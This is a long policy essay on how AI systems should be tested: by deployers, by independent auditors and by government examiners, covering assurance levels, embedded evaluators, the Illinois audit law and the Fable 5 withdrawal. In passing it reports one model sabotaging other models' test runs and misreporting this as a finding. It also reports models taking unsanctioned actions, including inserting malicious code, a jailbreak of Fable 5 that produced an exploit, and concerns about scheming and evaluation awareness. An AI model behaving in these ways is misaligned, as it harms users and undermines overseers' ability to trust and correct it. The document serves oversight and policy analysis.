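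*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general capabilities index. A buyer who relied on the index would not have known that its leaders still fall short at this work.

The errors from the October round show why the grader has to understand the work. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The report would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not know how to run such an experiment. Testing can also justify more automation. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude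 Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Both examples support the claim that a user's own test finds things that don't show up in a supplier's figures or a general ranking. But the tests measured accuracy and quality of work, not whether a model was aligned. The testers were also unusually able, because one group worked at a research university and the other evaluates AI professionally.

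### How many users check

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, by Paige Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025), uses a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to examine how common such checks are. About 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, and 79 percent of those got models from the supplier of their health records system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61 percent had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to check, as were those that built their own models.

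So two years after the sepsis study, well over a third of the hospitals using these models did not report even a basic accuracy check. The link with operating margins suggests that a lack of money and staff is part of the reason. Testing an agent takes more of both than testing a model that produces a single score.

But money cannot be the whole explanation. Ho and colleagues cite press reports that a leading US law firm spent more than a year trying out an AI legal assistant without rigorously measuring whether it raised productivity.

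New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and it must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

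In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool plays a large enough part in their decisions to be covered. An outsider therefore cannot distinguish exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

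The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

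The New York record is weak evidence about how carefully the hospital group would check its invoice agent, because the group itself would lose money on wrong payments. It is better evidence about how deployers test when the harm falls on other people. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts the applicants it rejects, and an employer that commissions an audit may only be creating evidence for those applicants' lawyers to use against it.

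### What a deployer cannot do alone

A deployer usually cannot inspect the model. The hospital group can disconnect the purchase-order database and see whether the agent invents orders, but it has no access to the training records that might explain why it does. It may not even have permission to test. Ho and colleagues describe a law school with its own experts on AI governance that almost signed a license forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product.

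A single organization also sees too few rare failures to find a pattern in them. Suppose the invoice agent makes a serious error once in every 100,000 invoices, and the hospital group processes 20,000 a year. The chance that the group sees no such error in a year is (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>20,000</sup>, or about 82 percent. If fifty customers of the same size combined a year's records, they could expect about ten errors in a million invoices. The software firm might see that pattern if customers reported their problems to it.

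The deployer also represents its own interests. The hospital group may reasonably care most about overpayments, and its interests can conflict with those of suppliers and patients. For example, an agent that pays late saves the hospital money.

Defenders of testing by deployers reply that buyers can overcome some of these obstacles by acting together or using their purchasing power. The law school had the clause removed after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues remark that the school may have had more leverage than it expected, or that the clause may just have been standard text. Federal agencies, which are much larger buyers, must make sure their AI contracts do not prevent them from testing tools in public-facing or high-stakes settings. A contract could also require a supplier to hand over logs, announce model updates and report failures that other customers have found.

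Sharing test data and incident reports helps deployers deal with rare failures. Nadella calls for companies to tell each other what went wrong and which controls failed. New York's rules allow an audit to combine several employers' hiring data. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has not yet used the tool. A group of hospitals could likewise share the cost of a test set and a register of incidents. The group would still be a second party, since all its members use the agent.

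These arrangements work best for large, organized buyers with similar needs. A small clinic has little power to change a standard contract, though it could benefit from terms that a larger buyer wins. Companies may hesitate to share failures that embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. Even a powerful customer is more likely to get the right to test a frontier lab's model than the right to examine how the lab trained it. Patients and unpaid suppliers would still depend on the buyers to include their interests in the tests.

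## The case for independent testers

A frontier lab has good reasons to withhold its training records from customers. An independent tester could read them under a duty of confidentiality and publish a conclusion that the hospital group, its patients and its suppliers could use. Investors already rely on this arrangement when an outside auditor examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on them.

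Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for bringing independent auditing to AI. They want outside auditors with deep access to confidential information to check frontier labs' claims about safety and security, and judge the labs' systems and practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that studies AI verification, and his co-authors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all test frontier models. The group knows the work well, and their organizations would probably get more of it if governments adopted the proposal.

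### What outsiders cannot check for themselves

Brundage and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for labs to publish more. Some details are trade secrets. Other details, such as a lab's analysis of how someone might use its model to build a biological weapon, would help attackers. A lab may also run its most dangerous models only inside the company, where people testing the public product won't find them. And a hospital's purchasing department could not interpret a published training log.

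Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, applies this argument to alignment in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is insufficient. First, a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the lab long before release, for example by corrupting its successor. Second, many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs. Third, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness.

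In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organization lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
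- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A tester who has only the finished model can examine the second claim and perhaps part of the fourth. The first requires evidence from training, which the case for self-certification also relies on. Apollo Research proposes that third parties examine this evidence too, including intermediate versions of the model, the reward signals used to train it and how the developer responded to warning signs.

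### Companies that grade their own work

A lab that tests its own model must decide whether the model is too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues argue that this pressures safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a release early. Even without such pressure, close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts and explain away warnings. An outsider brings different expertise and has less reason to go along with the group. Brundage and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about regulators deferring too much to a manufacturer's own certification.

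They have less direct evidence from AI. They report that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. That is good evidence that outside testers find problems that developers miss. But both institutes are government bodies, so their success is weaker evidence about private testers, who have no public authority and often depend on a lab's goodwill for access.

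A tester that works with several labs can also compare them. Suppose three labs each report that their monitoring catches nearly all attempts by a model to falsify records. If the tester finds that one lab calculates its catch rate from only the attempts its monitoring flagged, it can correct the comparison and show that lab how the others measure the rate. A buyer reading the three system cards might never notice that the labs calculate their rates differently.

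If buyers can't tell careful labs from careless ones, a careless lab can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions. Credible audits would let the careful lab prove that its claims are true. They would also spare each customer the expense of a separate investigation. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is a lot for one hospital group but only $6,000 to $12,000 each if fifty split it.

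The benefits of independent testing shrink if only some labs take part, because the public remains exposed to risks from the labs that stay out. The participating labs still bear the cost.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

"Independently audited" can describe anything from a few weeks of testing to years of continuous inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion.

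AAL-1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one system that lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors send requests to several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch its safety filters on and off. They also run their own private tests for dangerous capabilities. They receive some confidential documents, interview key staff and get written statements about training, but they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A reader must trust that the company has hidden nothing, that its practice matches its documents and that more skillful testing would not have brought out further abilities. The conclusion goes out of date quickly, and readers can learn little from it about the company's other systems.

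**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes at least months and costs around $1 million or more. The auditors see part of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of the company's computing use, details of past incidents and the company's full written argument that the system is safe. They interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described, look for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but the reader must still trust that the samples were representative and that the company was not actively deceiving the auditors.

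An AAL-3 (high assurance) audit runs for several years, and the auditors can examine anything in the company. They have full access to the models and training data, monitor them continuously, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. They should detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. A reader has to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

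**AAL-4, very high assurance,** is continuous and assumes that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect facilities at short notice, check computer hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The remaining risks are evasion techniques that no expert has thought of and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

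Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because few outside assessments had reached even that level by the end of 2025. Most testers had the same access as any member of the public. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Access has since improved in places. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI.

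The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend on tools that are not ready. To rule out a secret training run, auditors need a reliable record of how a company's chips have been used, which is technically hard to produce. They also need secure environments where they can study a model without being able to copy it, and where the company can't watch their tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues guessed in January 2026 that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon.

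Higher assurance levels mainly protect the reader against being misled by the company, and offer less protection against a model that misleads the company too. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. If the lab's engineers sincerely believe that a model is aligned and no available test shows otherwise, giving auditors more access will confirm the engineers' sincerity without establishing that the model is aligned.

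### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier labs called for outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo welcomed the call but warned that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

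The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, sets out what would make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed it, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and the heads of several testing organizations. The letter asks all frontier AI companies to admit evaluators on five conditions:

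1. Evaluators are independent of the companies and keep full editorial control.
2. Each company admits several organizations with different expertise and lets them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board, and companies may redact findings only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
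4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that survives such conclusions.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged staff, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The second condition is unusual because most certificates give one body's verdict, while the Forum wants readers to see when competent testers disagree. This is useful in alignment, where a single confident verdict could hide a dispute about what the evidence means. The signatories also say this kind of evaluation complements wider outside scrutiny, and they want companies to open up to independent researchers.

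### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on these developers, but not an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the act as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law starts to take effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

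As passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The firm that built the invoice agent would almost certainly be exempt.

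The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The Senate's text does not require a license or accreditation. It bars the company from tying payment to the audit's result. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that under the signed law neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other.

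The audit examines whether the company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. If an agent paid €600,000 to fraudsters, the loss would be far below the $1 billion threshold.

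The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs a report that states whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company can remove trade secrets and security details but must describe in general terms what it removed and why.

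A company that fails to commission an audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the smallest covered company's annual revenue, and no more than the likely price of an AAL-2 audit. For companies of this size, bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the penalty.

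### Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers can choose another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties themselves, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

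Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. Under a related requirement, they should receive access to such things as the model's chain of thought, the internal signals it produces as it works and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access goes beyond AAL-1.

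The Code exempts a developer from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the Code. An overview titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this judgment rests partly on comparable benchmark scores, which are weak evidence about alignment. The second is when the developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed, so a shortage of testers releases developers from the duty.

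This chapter of the Code applies to providers of models, not providers of AI systems (European Commission, 2025). Appendix 3.5 could therefore lead to an outside evaluation of the model that the invoice agent runs on, but not of the agent itself.

### Compliance with a framework and behavior of a model

Illinois and the EU Code give outsiders different things to establish. Suppose a lab promises in its framework that staff will test each new model for a tendency to falsify records and that a committee will read the results before release. A compliance auditor checks that staff ran the test, the committee met before the release and somebody had the authority to delay it. The lab could pass this audit even if its model invents purchase orders whenever a database goes down, because the lab's test may never have included that situation. A lab with a well-behaved model could also fail the audit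 because its committee met a week late.

To support a claim about the model's behavior, an outsider has to test the model or at least check whether the developer's tests justify its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI companies, distinguishes these two tasks. In a "confirmatory" assessment, the outsider examines how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the result. In a "robustness" assessment, the outsider uses its own methods. Appendix 3.5 calls for outside evaluation of the model itself, while an AAL-2 audit combines outside testing with a review of the developer's work.

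The value of a compliance audit also depends on how demanding the framework is. Illinois lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company can therefore pass more easily by promising less. It can also weaken its framework and still comply with the new version, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

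Such an audit is still useful because somebody checks whether the company keeps its voluntary promises, and in Illinois a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. Internal controls also matter for risks that no test of a single model would reveal. But a hospital group that reads "the developer substantially complied" learns something about the lab's conduct and very little about the model it uses to pay bills.

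### Objections and replies

Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of those who are have worked for the labs or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for an audit and bring in specialists as subcontractors. For example, a large accounting firm could supply staff who know how to interview employees and trace documents, while a small testing organization examines the model. Former lab employees could work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. An accreditation program would help buyers identify competent auditors, and automation could do some of the repetitive work.

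These measures look adequate for a handful of frontier labs, particularly since Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare. But they would not be enough for the thousands of companies that build agents on the labs' models. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only integrate or deploy other firms' systems. They argue that labs should come first, because improving a model benefits every product built on it, and because nobody can fully trust an audit of an agent unless the model inside it has also been audited. They also accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments.

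Critics also worry that audits will become box-ticking, because it is easier to check that a document exists than to judge whether its reasoning is sound. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing has this problem. They want auditors to choose their own methods, widen an investigation when something looks wrong and attack systems creatively, as security testers do when they try to break into a company's network. A supervisory body, modeled on the one that oversees American auditors of public companies, would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials.

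The Illinois law includes little of this. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Until such criteria exist, auditors will largely decide for themselves what counts as a thorough audit.

Another objection is that an audit could make people trust a system more than the evidence justifies. The public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less, a difference accountants call the "expectations gap." Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors while their frauds were under way. In AI, an auditor may examine a lab's best-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company, or the lab may add a new tool a week after the audit ends.

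Brundage and colleagues reply that every report should state its assurance level, what the auditors left out and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. A material change to the model or its safeguards should automatically downgrade the certificate until someone reviews it. Apollo's pilot follows part of this advice, because OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

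Careful wording in an audit report helps people who read it, but the hospital group's purchasing department is more likely to read in the software firm's brochure that independent experts have audited the underlying model. The audit may have lasted three weeks and tested only whether the model would help with cyberattacks, in which case the department can't learn from it whether the agent will invent purchase orders.

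Defenders of self-certification object that each outsider with access to a lab's secrets makes theft more likely. Companies in other industries face a similar risk when they let a potential buyer examine confidential files, and they often manage it by restricting the review to a closed environment and a small team with no role in business decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same methods, along with monitored computers and on-site work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside the company can give testers deeper access under stronger security controls. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and the deepest audits would expose the most valuable material to the largest number of outsiders.

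## The case for government examiners, or examiners licensed by government

A private tester can examine only what a lab agrees to show it, and if the lab ignores its findings, the tester can do little except publish them. A government can legally compel the lab to cooperate, give its testers secret intelligence about possible attackers, and keep a dangerous model off the market. Some therefore argue that the state should test frontier models itself, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the riskiest medical devices before sale. Others argue that private organizations should do the testing under a public body that licenses them and disciplines those that do it badly.

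### Testing before release in Washington and London

The American examiner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 it signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This gives a state examiner an advantage over a private tester, who can ask a model to design a weapon but may need secret information to judge whether the design would work.

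Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI systems before and after release and works with developers to fix problems, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Anthropic gave them several early versions, and its engineers used the range of weaknesses they found to improve the filters, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

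The British institute also tests alignment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four frontier models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage.

The institute's cybersecurity tests had a worse outcome, the nineteen unsanctioned actions that Schwab and colleagues mention. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found such actions in ten of the runs, or about 8 percent. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had given the models internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. State testers can evidently find serious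 misbehavior, but they can also expose outsiders to it, as the labs did in their own tests.

Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel labs to cooperate, though that power is supposed to set a state examiner apart. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal right to see a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI. According to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the White House had decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models, but had reversed that decision by October. British testers can therefore lose access even when a lab is willing to cooperate.

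The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI, by contrast, has proposed that a stronger CAISI become the US government's main evaluator of frontier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the same proposal would write several state AI laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. A single federal examiner would suit a company that might otherwise face many state examiners.

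### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The framework is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

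The order gave CAISI a smaller role than its record might suggest. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that responsibility for testing went to several national security organizations instead. This choice of examiner affected what is tested. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall well below the NSA's threshold and still invent purchase orders when a database goes down.

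Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organizations working on cyber defense. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

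Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter did not detail the government's concern, and argued that a narrow flaw should not be enough to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then reproduced the exploit with every other model it tried, including much weaker ones.

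The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had also agreed to security commitments.

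The episode shows that a government can stop a release in a way no private tester could, but it is much weaker evidence that a government will stop the right one. Anthropic had worked with US officials and the British institute on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the withdrawal followed a report from another company. Officials then used export law, which was written for a different purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada is challenging the directive in court.

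Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, and makes the argument at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but says that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, a request from officials carried an implicit threat.

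The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the political right. The description fits what happened to OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. But an ordinary license has published conditions, and an applicant can appeal a refusal. The two companies had neither protection, so "licensing" may be too favorable a term. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls their treatment the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release.

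### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether the provider complies with the Act, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

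Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

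These powers address many of the complaints about the American withdrawal, since a provider can read the rules in advance and challenge the outcome. But the Commission does not approve models before release. It can use these powers only after it learns of a problem, and by then a model may have been on sale for months.

### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

The best-known plan for licensing private examiners is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them fast enough. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods.

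For invoice agents, the government might require that no more than one payment in 100,000 go to the wrong account. One regulator might test agents by staging database failures, while another might monitor live payments and freeze suspicious ones. The software firm would choose between them. If a regulator's clients kept exceeding the limit, the government could suspend or revoke the regulator's license, and the clients would have to find another. This penalty is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

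The threat works only if the government can tell which regulators are lax. It can do this by counting wrong payments, which are frequent, but catastrophes are too rare to count this way. Suppose a careful regulator's clients together have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance. After five years, the careful regulator has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 95 percent chance. The government would therefore learn very little from outcomes about how well each regulator had checked for severe misalignment.

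California has considered a voluntary version. Early drafts of Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer with a certificate would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The attorney general could revoke a body's designation if it systematically departed from its own plan, lost its independence from the industry, let its methods become obsolete or certified a product that caused significant harm. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025, the first year of a two-year session.

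Most of those grounds concern the examiner's conduct, so the attorney general could act before anything went wrong. The legal protection is harder to defend. If a lax examiner certified the invoice agent, a patient whose medicine arrived late would have a weaker case against the software firm, and revoking the examiner's designation later would not help the patient.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body that would judge auditors by the quality of their work and could withdraw a lax auditor's credentials. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board is a nonprofit supervised by the US securities regulator. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, reading the files behind their opinions. It can fine a firm, order it to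 improve or bar it from auditing public companies. The AI version would also be a nonprofit, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

This approach suits alignment better than judging by outcomes. An inspector reviewing the file on an AI audit could see that nobody had tested what the model did when a database failed, even if the model had not yet caused harm.

Reputation is a poor safeguard when outsiders cannot see an examiner's failures, or when one client pays so much that the examiner will risk its reputation to keep that client. Both conditions are likely in frontier AI, where there are few clients and much is secret. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, uses the record of financial auditors and credit rating agencies to examine the argument that auditors need less regulation because they have reputations to protect. She rejects strict liability, under which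 an examiner would pay for failures even if it had been careful, as unsuitable for AI. She would require accreditation and independence from the start, as the EU does for notified bodies.

### Objections and replies

Critics of state testing doubt that governments can hire the right people. AISI pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government and finding dozens of vulnerabilities. One institute's success does not prove that every government could build another. Licensing would not create more experts either. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials consider the existing private evaluators too close to the labs.

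A more serious problem is that government examination can be slow. Anthropic's public model was offline for almost three weeks while the company and officials examined a single technique, and Mythos 5's users in cyber defense lost access for two of those weeks. A statute could set deadlines, but they may be too short for a hard question about alignment. Private examiners can change their tests without waiting for new legislation, which is the main attraction of Hadfield and Clark's plan.

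The White House did not plan to publish the framework it had drawn up under the June order and would share the details only with selected companies, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes objections to this secrecy from both a group that wants stronger AI rules and an opponent of heavy regulation. There are good reasons to keep a test for cyberattacks secret, since labs could train their models on the questions and attackers could learn from them. But those reasons do not apply to the rules on which models qualify, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal.

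The hardest objection concerns political power. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what models may say. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when Commerce restricted its models, and Transformer suspects that the feud explains the withdrawal better than the security risk does. Conner imagines officials giving one political party, but not the other, early access to a new model before an election.

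Defenders of state power reply that these are reasons to write a proper law. Anthropic itself said on the day of the withdrawal that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership. The June order may have made such a law easier to carry out. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's benchmark is the kind of measuring tool a mandatory system would need.

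Licensing private examiners spreads power more widely, because several organizations would have to reach the same improper verdict to keep a model off the market. But officials could still threaten the examiners' licenses, and politicians can abolish an oversight board. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and give its work to the securities regulator, although the Senate dropped the measure.

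## Evidence from electrical goods and toys: does outside testing catch more?

A badly made lamp can electrocute its owner or set fire to a building. For decades, European law has let the maker declare a lamp safe, while American workplace rules have required an outside laboratory to approve it. Lamps should be an easy way to find out whether outside testing catches more faults, since the tests are well established and anyone can buy a lamp and repeat them.

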